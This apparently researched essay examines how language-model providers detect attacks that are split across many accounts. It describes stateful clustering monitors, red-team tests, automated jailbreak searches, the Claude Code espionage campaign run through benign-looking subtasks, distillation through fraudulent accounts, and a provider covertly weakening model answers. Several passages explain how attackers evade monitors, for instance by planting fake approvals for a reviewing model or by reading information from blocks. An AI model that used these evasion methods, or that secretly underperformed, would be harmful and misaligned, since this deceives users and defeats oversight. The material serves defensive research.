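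An attacker can divide a harmful task for a language model into parts that each look like ordinary work and send them from different accounts. In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) found that an ordinary embedding model is poor at detecting such attacks, because the parts may have little in common except their purpose. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a real campaign in which attackers used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against thirty targets around the world by giving it small tasks that looked like defensive security work. Anthropic identified the operation later by combining evidence from separate sessions.

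Reviewing conversations in groups after the fact was already established by then. Axios' *Anthropic's new weapon to detect abuse* (2024) describes Clio, a system that removes personal details from conversations, groups similar ones and gives each group a title and a summary. Anthropic's analysts can then look for groups that suggest abuse, such as one titled "generate misleading content for campaign fundraising emails". This can reveal kinds of misuse that nobody had thought to search for, but analysts read the summaries long after the model has answered.

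### An online monitor

Brown and colleagues designed a monitor that groups requests as they arrive and can refuse one before the model acts on it. It goes through five steps for each request:

1. A standard stateless monitor reads the request, together with the conversation so far, and gives it a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. An embedding model turns the same text into a list of numbers.
3. The system compares this embedding with the centre of every existing cluster, which is roughly the average of the embeddings in it. The request joins the closest cluster, and the centre moves slightly towards it. If even the closest cluster is too far away, the request starts a new one.
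4. The system adds the request and its score to the cluster's record, leaving out exact repeats.
5. If the request or its cluster looks suspicious enough, a second language model reads the request alongside the most suspicious earlier ones in the cluster, and decides whether to allow it. Otherwise the request goes ahead.

The system calls the second model in either of two cases. The first is when the new request scores high, but not high enough to be refused outright. The second is when weaker evidence has accumulated across the cluster. To detect this, the system adds up the cluster's k highest scores, where k is a small number the defender chooses, and checks whether the total exceeds a group threshold. It also requires k earlier requests to have scored above some minimum, so that one or two high scores are not enough to meet the group condition.

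The second model has instructions to give more weight to offensive steps that recur in different sessions than to repetition within one session, and not to refuse only because requests mention vulnerabilities or hacking competitions. It must also treat all the evidence as untrusted text, since an attacker could put orders for the monitor in a prompt.

### Five weak signals

Suppose five accounts each send one request, and all the requests land in the same cluster. The stateless monitor refuses any request that scores 0.80 or more. The group threshold is 1.5, k is 4, and the minimum score is 0.25.

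| Account | Score | Sum of the four highest scores so far |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.40 | 1.05 |
| D | 0.45 | 1.50 |
| E | 0.50 | 1.70 |

The stateless monitor would allow all five requests, since the highest score is well below 0.80. The fourth request brings the sum to exactly 1.50, which does not exceed the threshold. The fifth request's 0.50 then replaces the 0.30 in the top four, raising the sum to 1.70. Since there are also four earlier requests above the minimum, the system sends the case to the second model. If that model classifies this as an attack, it refuses E's request, but the other four accounts already have their answers.

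Adding up only the highest scores keeps busy topics from causing false alarms. A hundred harmless requests that score 0.02 each add up to 2.00, which would exceed the threshold, but their top four add up to just 0.08. Averaging the scores could miss an attack. If the five suspicious requests shared a cluster with 95 harmless ones at 0.02, the average would be about 0.04 and the cluster would look harmless, even though its top four scores would still add up to 1.70.

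The sum cannot show what the five people wanted. In the week a new kind of ransomware spreads, dozens of administrators in Priya's position may paste the same ransom note and suspicious code into a chatbot. Their requests would form a tight cluster with several moderate scores, just as a divided attack might. The second model reads the requests to tell such cases apart, and it needs to do this well because the earlier steps will keep sending it clusters of requests from worried administrators.

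### The cost of keeping a history

The obvious way to find related requests is to compare each new one with everything the service has already received. If there are N past transcripts and each embedding has d numbers, this takes about d × N multiplications per request. Sorting all the transcripts into fresh clusters each time would take about d × N². Brown and colleagues' method has a cost per request of roughly

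dM + M log M + qR

where M is the number of clusters. The first term is the cost of comparing the request with M cluster centres, and the second is the cost of sorting the results. R is the cost of running the second model, and q is 1 if the system calls it and 0 if it does not. The standard monitor adds a fixed amount. The number of past transcripts does not appear, because one centre stands in for all the requests in its cluster.

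Suppose a service has a million past transcripts in 2,000 clusters, and each embedding has 1,000 numbers. Comparing a new request with every transcript would take a billion multiplications, while comparing it with each cluster's centre would take two million. Rebuilding the clusters from scratch would take about a million billion multiplications.

The number of clusters grows as people raise new topics, and Brown and colleagues found that the amount of stored data grew in proportion. The system limits this somewhat by merging two clusters when the same requests keep matching both. Clusters should also multiply more slowly than traffic as long as users keep returning to the same subjects, so the repetition that makes text hard to monitor also helps limit storage. In the tests, about 99% of requests took hardly any longer than with the standard monitor alone, and most of the extra delay fell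 on the few requests that went to the second model.

TwinGate keeps two embeddings of each past request and compares every new request with all of them. Sun and colleagues trained the model that produces the first embedding to place the parts of a harmful task close together, even when their wording has nothing in common. If a new request's first embedding is close enough to that of any earlier request, the system blocks the new request without having a second model read the text. The second embedding captures literal meaning, and the system uses it to recognise near-repeats of earlier requests and give them the same verdict as before. This protects popular harmless questions from being mistaken for a coordinated attack, although a wrong verdict on a popular question would presumably be repeated too.

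Sun and colleagues report that TwinGate blocked at least one part in more than 76% of divided attacks, with a false-positive rate below 0.2%. On a smaller test set, it first intervened around the third part on average. When they required three related earlier requests instead of one, recall fell from 77% to 51%, which shows that a divided attack may leave little evidence.

The reported false-positive rate is probably lower than it would be in practice, because Sun and colleagues removed any harmless request that an existing safety classifier had flagged, and people like Priya write many such requests. The system also needs a lot of storage. One 40-gigabyte processor held about six million past requests, so its memory would fill up in 100 minutes at the test's rate of 1,000 requests per second. Merging similar old entries reduced the storage needed, and the system worked almost as well when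 it stored one entry for every four requests.

### Results in simulated traffic

To test their monitor, Brown and colleagues built a realistic attack that divided hacking exercises among separate accounts, so that each account's transcript looked like routine engineering. A weak model coordinated the work and a stronger one carried it out. The weak model could solve none of the exercises alone, but solved 37% of them this way. The attack could also take more than twice as many actions as earlier kinds of attack before a standard monitor caught it.

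They then hid these attacks in simulated traffic by adding 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each attack conversation, taken from public records of coding agents and web assistants. They used 50 attack tasks and drew a new set of harmless conversations five times. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests. The false-positive rate was the share of harmless conversations with at least one refusal. Both monitors used the same model, GPT-4.1 mini, so a stronger model could not explain the difference in their results.

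| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100, with more refusals | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100, with more refusals | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The stateful monitor did better in every comparison, though not overwhelmingly. At 100 to one, it caught about 11 more of every 100 attacks with the same false alarm rate. The last two rows may be more useful to a provider, since they show that at the same recall the stateful monitor disturbed fewer than half as many harmless users.

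The stateful monitor also tended to catch attacks earlier. Brown and colleagues counted the harmful steps an attacker completed before detection. The 99th percentile, which covers all but the slowest 1% of cases, fell from 37.2 steps with the standard monitor to 25.4 with the stateful one. But the stateful setting in that comparison also caught more attacks, 85.0% compared with 68.3% for the standard setting, so part of the gain may come from refusing more readily.

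At a fixed threshold, a stateless monitor catches the same attacks however much background traffic there is. In a stateful monitor, harmless requests can land in the same clusters as an attack and obscure it, and Brown and colleagues found that its advantage over a stateless monitor narrows as the background traffic becomes very large. A real service may have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each attack, and at that scale even an error rate of 1.47% would affect many people. The experiment is therefore good evidence that combining weak signals helps, but much weaker evidence of how many attacks a stateful monitor would catch on a large public service.

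### The red-team exercise

Six testers then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor. They made more than 100,000 attempts in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user names. They had much more information than a real attacker would, because a dashboard showed them each request's score and cluster.

The exercise exposed two faults. The system sometimes split related requests between neighbouring clusters, so no single cluster contained enough evidence to trigger a review. It also kept ambiguous requests on record for too long, which led to false alarms. Brown and colleagues changed the monitor to check several nearby clusters at once, then remove duplicates and rank the evidence before passing it to the second model.

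Brown and colleagues designed the monitor for attacks divided among accounts, but it unexpectedly caught ordinary jailbreak attempts as well. People working on a jailbreak tend to reuse variants of the same text, even after switching to a new user name, so their attempts gathered in the same clusters. The more related material the monitor had from other sessions, the more often it flagged a harmful request. Additional text from the same conversation helped at first, but made little difference beyond a few thousand words.

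This suggests that the monitor benefits from the failed attempts most attackers make. When Daniel returned on Tuesday with a new account, a monitor that groups requests by meaning would probably have put his first attempt with Monday's failures.

Some testers tried to deceive the second model by planting false evidence, such as made-up approvals, in their requests. The defence caught 528 of these 644 sessions, or 82%. It also caught all 29 sessions in which testers split a task within one conversation. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who works hard enough at disguise can still complete part of a task.

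### Stopping automated jailbreak searches

In November 2026, Sabolić and colleagues tested whether the same design could stop automated searches for a jailbreak. They used Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which UK AISI had published in February, and PAIR, an older attack in which a language model keeps revising its attempts based on the responses. They took 35 target requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests for safety testing, and deliberately chose mostly difficult ones. A difficult request takes a longer search, which gives a stateful monitor more attempts to examine.

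Their version of the monitor waits until a cluster has five different requests, then shows it to a second model. If that model judges the cluster to be an attack, the monitor refuses every later request that falls in that cluster. If not, the second model reviews it again when the cluster has 11 different requests, then 23, then 47, roughly doubling each time. Even a cluster of a million different requests would need only 18 reviews.

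| Attack | Success against the stateless classifier | Success against the stateful monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary Point Jailbreaking | 77% | 0% |
| PAIR | 80% | 9% |

Boundary Point Jailbreaking needed hundreds of thousands of queries in UK AISI's tests, but here the monitor blocked its clusters within the first few queries. After that, every attempt got the same refusal, so the responses no longer showed which attempts were better. Sabolić and colleagues also tried ten easier requests to check that the result did not depend on choosing difficult ones, and the attack failed on all ten.

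The figure for PAIR is less settled. Its success rate ranged from 7% to 13% with three other classifiers in place of the original. A better-tuned version of PAIR reached about 26% with the same number of queries. The researchers then rewrote the instructions for the classifier that checks individual requests, and the improved attack's success rate fell to 0% in a test on 15 of the targets. Neither the attack nor the defence had been tuned very thoroughly, so the exact numbers matter less than the large drop from the stateless results.

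The stateful monitor refused 3.5% of harmless requests, ten times the stateless classifier's 0.35%. The rate would probably be higher on real traffic, because Sabolić and colleagues had removed borderline prompts from their harmless sample. One likely reason the monitor refused more than the classifier is that this version blocks whole clusters, so after a single wrong judgement it refuses everyone who later asks about the same subject. In Brown and colleagues' original version, the second model decides on each request it receives, which takes more computation but limits the damage from a mistake.

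The defender can adjust how similar requests must be to share a cluster, but this involves the trade-off that Hooda and colleagues described. A loose standard puts more harmless requests into large clusters that the second model then flags, while a strict one splits an attack into many small clusters that never reach the five members needed for a review. Requiring more members before a review reduced the number of calls to the second model and left the false-positive rate about the same.

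Sabolić and colleagues adapted attacks to the design, and these still succeeded, in some cases against every target. Their monitor used general-purpose models with written instructions, and a provider could do better with classifiers trained for the task or other ways of connecting requests. But the history of image classifiers suggests that a stateful monitor is most reliable against attackers who have not prepared for it. Such a monitor is still useful, because many more people can run a published attack unchanged than can do the research needed to adapt one.

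Providers have begun to use information from more than one conversation in their deployed safeguards. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that it had improved how well its Astra model's safeguards handle "cross conversation context", alongside detection that runs after the fact. It did not explain how this works or how many attacks it catches.

Clustering requests also does not identify who sent them. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) considers a case in which the provider receives exactly the same requests whether several accounts are pooling their answers or belong to strangers with a common interest. The provider cannot tell the two apart from the text of the requests, so it has to look for other evidence that the accounts are connected.

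## Connecting accounts to a single attacker

A provider that attributed all similar requests to one person would hold Priya responsible for what strangers with the same problem had asked, but treating every account as a separate person would give Daniel a clean record whenever he opened a new one. To connect accounts to a single attacker, the provider needs to find similarities between them that would be unlikely among strangers with a common interest.

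### The evidence and its innocent explanations

A shared payment card is one of the better clues that several accounts belong to the same attacker, because few strangers pay with the same card. But a company may put a hundred employees' accounts on one card, and a stolen card identifies its owner instead of the thief.

Network addresses are weaker evidence, since everyone in an office may share one. Attackers can also use other people's addresses. Bloomberg Government's *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026) reports an official warning that Chinese state hackers work through hijacked devices in homes and small offices. One such botnet infected more than 200,000 devices. The address in a provider's log may therefore belong to a family with an infected device, and the attacker may use another family's address the next day.

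Device details, such as browser version and screen size, can also be nearly identical for different people, as when a firm issues the same laptop to all its staff. Accounts that start, pause and resume together may belong to one attacker, but unrelated programs that run on the hour and students with the same deadline can show the same pattern. Long, unusual wording shared between accounts is good evidence of a connection, unless thousands of developers have copied it from a popular tutorial.

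Attackers who use stolen credentials are harder still to identify, because all the account evidence points to the victim. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole a company's API keys, the secret codes that identify a customer's programs. They used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The provider then has to separate two users of one account instead of linking several accounts to one attacker.

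Several weak clues together can be convincing, but only if they are independent. Suppose Daniel opens a new account from a university's network on Tuesday, using a new card, and 10,000 other people open accounts that day. Of these, 2% connect from the same university, and one in 500 asks about ransomware in words like Daniel's. If the two clues are independent, we would expect only 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.002 = 0.4 unrelated accounts to have both by chance, so an account that has both is more likely to be Daniel's than not. But if a lecturer at the university set an exercise on ransomware that morning, 30 of the 200 other accounts from the university might match Daniel's wording, and any one matching account would probably be a student's.

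Resellers make this harder, because one account may serve many people. Anthropic investigated an account that had drafted a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The account was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One of them had spent about an hour on the application. The reseller logged in through intermediary servers that a previously banned network of accounts had also used. That link was good evidence against the reseller, but it didn't show what the other customers were doing.

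### An espionage campaign in pieces

Brown and colleagues cite the espionage campaign that Anthropic reconstructed from separate sessions. It came to light in mid-September 2025, and Anthropic attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the operators targeted roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The operators had Claude Code do an estimated 80 to 90% of the hands-on work.

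The attackers' software split the operation into small technical tasks and tracked the results across sessions. Claude received only these tasks, each of which looked legitimate, and not the full plan. The attackers also claimed to work for security firms that were testing defences.

At its peak the operation sent thousands of requests, at a sustained rate of several operations per second, which no human could match. Claude received far more text than it produced, which Anthropic took as a sign that the model was analysing stolen data instead of writing explanations. Anthropic says it detected the attack because the activity was sustained. These patterns are good evidence of automation, but a legitimate security firm testing a client's network with AI agents might produce much the same ones. They also do not show that two accounts have the same owner.

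Investigators spent the next ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as they found them and notifying the affected organisations. That is fast for an investigation, but slow compared with an attack that runs at several operations per second. Anthropic does not say how many accounts there were or what linked them, so the case shows that a provider can reconstruct a campaign split across accounts, but not how often such attempts would succeed. Anthropic then began developing ways to detect autonomous attacks earlier and new techniques for investigating distributed ones.

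### Distillation through thousands of accounts

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. But Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so a Chinese company that wants Claude's outputs has to get them through someone else's account or a fake one.

A single distillation request is hard to distinguish from ordinary use. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, which a real analyst might also request. The prompt looked suspicious only because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

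In that February report, Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges, from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese AI companies. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times, and Anthropic traced requests to specific researchers through details attached to them. Moonshot used several types of account, which made its campaign harder to recognise as one operation, but request details matched the public profiles of its senior staff. MiniMax's activity fitted its published product plans, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Many ordinary customers also switch quickly to new models, so the switch alone would be weak evidence.

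By September, Anthropic had attributed further campaigns to seven companies. The largest was Alibaba's, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. The last column of this table shows the reported exchanges per account per day.

| Company and period | Fraudulent accounts | Exchanges | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, busiest day | over 3,500 | nearly 3 million | about 860 |
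| Zhipu, ten days | 273 | 770,609 | about 280 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | over 1,500 | over 400,000 | about 13 |
| Moonshot, ten days | 5,380 | almost 300,000 | about 6 |

A daily limit on each account would have hindered Alibaba but not Moonshot, whose accounts averaged fewer requests than many students send. The content of Moonshot's requests was also ordinary because, according to Anthropic, Moonshot was forwarding its own customers' requests to Claude and presenting the replies as coming from its Kimi model. Real customers write in their own words and at irregular times, so Anthropic could not have connected the accounts by wording or timing and had to rely on how they were created and run.

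Even when a provider has good evidence that accounts are linked, it may not know who is behind them. Anthropic found one reseller's network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved to a second, and some accounts in that pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes attribution as a step its investigators take "where the evidence allows". A provider can close fake accounts without knowing who used them, but it needs much more evidence to publicly accuse a company.

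Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders cannot inspect its logs, but its account has some outside support. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) notes that OpenAI made similar accusations. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory issued on 8 September, names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name outside China) and describes campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies may have relied partly on the accusing companies' records, in which case their agreement would not be fully independent.

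The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that companies look for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for subscriptions used far more than their price would suggest. A start-up could match both descriptions on the day it launches a product. The agencies' recommendation to compare activity across model providers and cloud platforms seems more promising, since a campaign may use several companies' models for different jobs. In one of Anthropic's cases, Zhipu collected answers from another American company's model and used Claude mainly to grade them, so neither provider could have seen the whole operation alone.

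China's commerce ministry replied the next day. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson called distillation a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models. The US advisory also calls distillation legitimate and useful, and AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) notes that it is not illegal. In Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), the president's technology adviser objects specifically to distillation that is large-scale, covert and aimed at stealing proprietary technology.

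The ministry defended the technique in its reply but did not address the fake accounts. Evidence that links accounts is directly relevant to whether somebody obtained access by deception, but less relevant to how much the outputs improved a rival's model, which is also in dispute. A US official told Reuters, in a report carried by AsiaOne, that industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

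Providers are also likely to miss small efforts. AsiaOne describes a project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages. Five thousand requests would hardly stand out on a large service. The university published its work, but someone who did the same in secret would leave no large network of accounts for investigators to find.

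### Why the log may not settle the question

In the cases above, the people running the accounts left evidence linking those accounts. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* examines what a provider can do when there is no such evidence.

Suppose three new accounts each ask for a harmless piece of code, and the three pieces together make a working attack tool. The accounts may all belong to one attacker, who combines the answers on his own computer, or to three programmers who have never met. The provider's records could show the same requests, times, addresses and account details in either case.

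A monitor is a rule that takes the log L, and perhaps a random number r, and returns a decision f(L, r). If L is the same in both cases, the decision is the same for any given r. Allowing all three requests therefore lets Daniel finish his tool, while blocking any of them means refusing an innocent programmer in the other case.

More computation does not help, because anything the monitor calculates from the log will also be the same in both cases. That includes embeddings, classifier scores, activations and the model's draft replies. A better classifier may identify more precisely what each piece of code does, but it still cannot determine whether the answers will end up with one person.

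The argument applies only to accounts that the provider can't link using its records. If Daniel reuses a card across accounts, the log differs from the one three strangers would leave, and a monitor can use that difference to link the accounts.

A defender can still stop some attacks by accepting false refusals. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* gives the best possible exchange rate for attackers who get one attempt and whose requests are indistinguishable from other users':

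S = max(0, 1 − B / D)

S is the attackers' success rate, B is the average number of harmless requests that the defender blocks, and D is the number of harmless requests it would have to block to stop every attack. An attacker needs every piece of a task, so the defender can stop the attack by blocking one piece. It does the least damage by blocking the piece that the fewest harmless users request. D is the number of harmless users who request that piece, summed over all the tasks.

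The researchers tested this on 91 programming tasks with a harmful purpose, run only in a closed test environment. Models refused each task as a whole but would supply the pieces, 365 across all the tasks. The test also included 11,393 matched requests for the same pieces, made for harmless reasons. D was 1,998, so stopping every attack would mean refusing 17.5% of the matched requests. A defender that could refuse only 1% of them, or about 114, would leave S at 1 − 114/1,998, or about 94%.

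A defender can stop far more attacks for each harmless request it refuses if harmless users keep returning from recognisable accounts while attackers arrive from new ones. In the best case, an ideal defender could stop every attack by refusing 0.8% of the matched requests, nearly all from newcomers. But this works only if attackers try once. With a 1% limit on refusals, their success rate would be 37% if they had two attempts and 92% if they had sixteen. To stop someone who keeps trying, the defender has to keep blocking, which also blocks harmless users who try again. Attackers learn from each refusal which approach failed, but the defender does not find out whether it refused an attacker or a harmless programmer.

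The researchers then compared ten policies, including a baseline with no defence and adaptations of TwinGate and of Brown and colleagues' monitor. Each policy could refuse at most 1% of the matched requests and 0.5% of ordinary traffic. On the main test, the best practical defence reduced the attackers' success from 100% to 97.6%. The adapted TwinGate and Brown monitors stopped no attacks at settings that met these limits. On task families that were new to the defences, attackers succeeded at least 99% of the time with one attempt and every time with two.

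One of the ten policies had an unfair advantage because the researchers gave it exact information on which piece each request would supply. With one tally for the whole service, it stopped every attack but refused more than 22% of the matched requests. With a separate tally for each group of linked accounts, it refused no harmless requests, but attackers who used new identities always succeeded. A comparison system that also had information on who would receive each answer stopped every attack without refusing anybody else. The policy was therefore missing information that linked requests to the same attacker.

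These results are bleaker than those of Brown and colleagues, probably because of the harmless traffic. Brown and colleagues hid their attacks among general coding and web tasks, few of which would have overlapped with the attackers' requests. The newer test used harmless requests generated to match the attackers', and nobody has published figures on how often real users make such requests. With only one matched request for each attack request, one practical defence held attackers to about 40% on their first attempt, though they reached 84% with five attempts. A provider could measure how often its harmless customers ask for the pieces it worries about to better understand its own position.

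### Identity checks, entry costs and verified access

The remedies in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* either add evidence from outside the log or limit what people can do with the answers. They include more reliable identification, reputation, payment, rate limits, restricted tools and permission for a defined kind of work. The researchers warn that these measures hinder legitimate access, and attackers can still try to get round them.

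Identity checks make it harder for one person to pose as many customers. Anthropic can require a check when it sees signs of abuse, such as resale or use from a country it does not serve, and it bans accounts that fail. Because only suspicious accounts are checked, most customers don't have to verify their identity. But a check only links an account to an identity document, so someone with a genuine passport can still resell the model's answers. The provider also then has records that connect real names to private conversations.

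Determined operators come back after a ban. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities. A stricter identity check might have delayed this, but it would also have applied to honest newcomers. Anthropic had already tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because fraudsters used those routes most. Students and small companies therefore face more checks. Strict checks may also completely shut out people without accepted documents and journalists with good reasons to stay anonymous.

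Charging for each new account works best against attacks that use up many accounts. If the provider had closed each account after 50 suspicious requests, UK AISI's 660,000-query jailbreak search would have needed 13,200 accounts. At $5 each, the accounts would have cost $66,000, 200 times as much as the queries.

The same $5 charge would do little to stop an attacker who divides a task among accounts. The 91 tasks had about four pieces each, so using a separate account for every piece would cost about $20 per task. The charge would not deter a large company either. For the 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's February report, the total would be $120,000, which is little compared with the cost of training a leading model. If an operator used stolen cards, the victims would pay. Honest users in poorer countries would feel the charge more than any of these attackers would.

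A provider could impose a waiting period instead of a charge, and restrict new accounts until they have some history. This would help create the recognisable groups that the favourable result depends on. But it would fail Priya if she opened her account the night ransomware locked the clinic's files.

Verified-access programmes give vetted people fuller help with sensitive work. Anthropic supports them by citing two cases in which researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins. The stated aims were largely medical, such as new painkillers, but the same work could produce paralysing agents. Anthropic's biology classifier let most of it through because it is designed to stop novices from making known weapons. Anthropic concluded that a classifier cannot reliably identify intent in such work, and that verified-access programmes are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological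 capabilities.

Security researchers have at least as much to gain, because monitors often mistake their questions for attacks. A programme can record who they are, where they work and what kind of help they need. The provider can then let a malware analyst examine malicious code without lifting the analyst's other restrictions. Ordinary users may benefit too, if the provider can apply stricter rules to sensitive requests from people outside the programme without stopping legitimate research.

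Vetting also has limits. In another of Anthropic's cases, a grant application for work on making a virus more transmissible seemed to come from civilian researchers, but they planned to do the work at a military institute. A respectable employer is therefore weak evidence of a harmless purpose. A verified account is also more valuable to steal, because the thief gets its permissions.

Programmes that rely on institutional credentials favour universities and large security firms. They tend to shut out independent researchers, hobbyists who find and report software flaws, and administrators like Priya who do security work only when something goes wrong. A provider could also accept references or a record of responsibly reported flaws, though reviewing them takes staff time.

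Geographical restrictions exclude many more people. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity connected with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Some of the scientists a provider turns away will go to a reseller, where their requests add to the harmless traffic that hides the attackers' requests.

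## Responding to attackers and updating the safeguards

A provider is rarely certain that a user is an attacker, so its response should match the strength of its evidence. An honest user may lose a minute to a mistaken refusal but could lose their job over a mistaken report to the police. The table lists eight responses in rough order of severity. The standards of evidence in the middle column are only suggestions, and providers set their own.

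| Response | Evidence to require | Harm if the suspicion is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the request | One high classifier score | The user has to rephrase or look elsewhere |
| Slow the account down | Several blocks in a short time | Work takes longer and automated jobs may fail |
| Use a weaker model | A moderate score on a sensitive subject | The user gets a worse answer |
| Ask for verification | Repeated sensitive requests that could well be honest | The user gives up some privacy, or loses access for lack of documents |
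| Suspend the account | A pattern across many requests, confirmed by a human reviewer | Work stops, sometimes for a whole organisation |
| Ban the user | Clear harmful intent, or several independent links to a banned account | The user permanently loses the service |
| Warn other companies | A confirmed attack and details specific to the attacker | Other companies repeat the mistake |
| Report to the authorities | Signs of a serious crime or a danger to people | The police investigate an innocent person |

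### The responses in use

Refusing a request needs the least evidence of any response because it affects only that request. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the Fable models, first released in June 2026, refuse all attempts to extract their reasoning. Classifiers also check any files and search results the models read, so a web page can cause a block even when the user has typed nothing suspicious. A single block should therefore count for little against an account.

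Slowing an account down mainly affects people who send many requests. *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs*, by the internet-scanning monitor GreyNoise, recommends limiting the request rate from three networks that featured heavily in attacks on AI servers. This would also slow down any honest customers of those networks. Anthropic instead makes probing more expensive by charging for some requests that its classifiers refuse. It does this to "disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards", but only in the categories with the fewest false alarms. The charge means attackers can't always practise for free, but it probably won't stop a determined one, since UK AISI's search of 660,000 queries cost only $330.

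In 2026 OpenAI began sending suspicious traffic from its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at hacking. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the rerouting at first applied to whole accounts, and the company planned to apply it to individual requests in most cases. Rerouting single requests does less harm when the check is wrong, because an honest programmer gets one weaker answer instead of losing access to the better model. Fable models also pass sensitive requests to a weaker model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that at first even the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade.

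OpenAI let users it had rerouted regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by proving their identity, under a programme announced in *Trusted Access for Cyber*. With the later GPT-5.5, it reduced refusals for vetted defenders doing work such as malware analysis, while still blocking help with stealing passwords. Verification suits cybersecurity requests like these, which often have an honest explanation, but some customers resent having to prove their innocence. A poster in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* complained that "false triggers about cybersecurity" were locking people out.

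OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes how the company suspends access to its most capable hacking models. If suspicious activity passes certain thresholds, the customer can lose access for seven days, unless an appeal succeeds sooner. If a business sends OpenAI a separate identifier for each of its users, OpenAI may suspend only the user in question, after human review and warnings. Without those identifiers, the whole organisation may lose access. If Priya's clinic relies on a support firm whose software runs on one of these models, another of the firm's customers could cause a suspension that leaves the clinic without help on the night of the ransomware attack.

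Bans work best against people who can't easily come back. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026) quotes Anthropic on the resellers' networks: "When one account is banned, a new one takes its place." A ban may therefore hurt an honest freelancer with one account more than an operator with 20,000.

The National CIO Review's *Claude AI Model Extraction* reports that, in the same case, Anthropic also shared technical indicators with other companies and the authorities. Indicators are details, such as network addresses, that others can search for in their own logs. An address may belong to a family with a hijacked device, so companies should treat a match as a reason to look more closely. If they ban matching accounts automatically, the family could lose several services because of one company's mistake and never learn which company made it.

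### What an attacker learns from a block

An attacker learns something from every block he can see. Suppose a defence blocks a share p of his attempts and he can't predict which ones. On average, each result then gives him at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information, where one bit is what somebody learns from a fair coin toss. If the defence blocks half his attempts, he learns up to one bit each time, but if it blocks 99% of them, he learns only about 0.08. Attackers therefore learn fastest near the point where a classifier starts to block, which Daniel had reached by the end of his ten lines. A stateful monitor that refuses everything in a suspicious cluster gives an attacker very little to work with.

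A provider can also wait before it acts. If it suspends Daniel the next day instead of straight after line 10, he will find it harder to guess which of his sixty requests was responsible. But he may get what he wants in the meantime, and an honest user who loses access after a delay will also struggle to work out why.

In June 2026 Anthropic tried weakening some of Claude Fable 5's answers without telling the user. It did this when the model's safeguards detected requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the infrastructure to train them. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the company had disclosed this in a 319-page document about the model and expected it to affect roughly 0.03% of traffic. Researchers and developers objected within hours, and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called it "secret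 sabotage". A day after the release, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible.

Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes Anthropic's reasons for originally choosing invisible safeguards. "Visible safeguards can be probed," so they have to be robust, which takes time. An invisible safeguard can cover a narrower set of requests and cause fewer false alarms. This is a real advantage, and Anthropic warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers.

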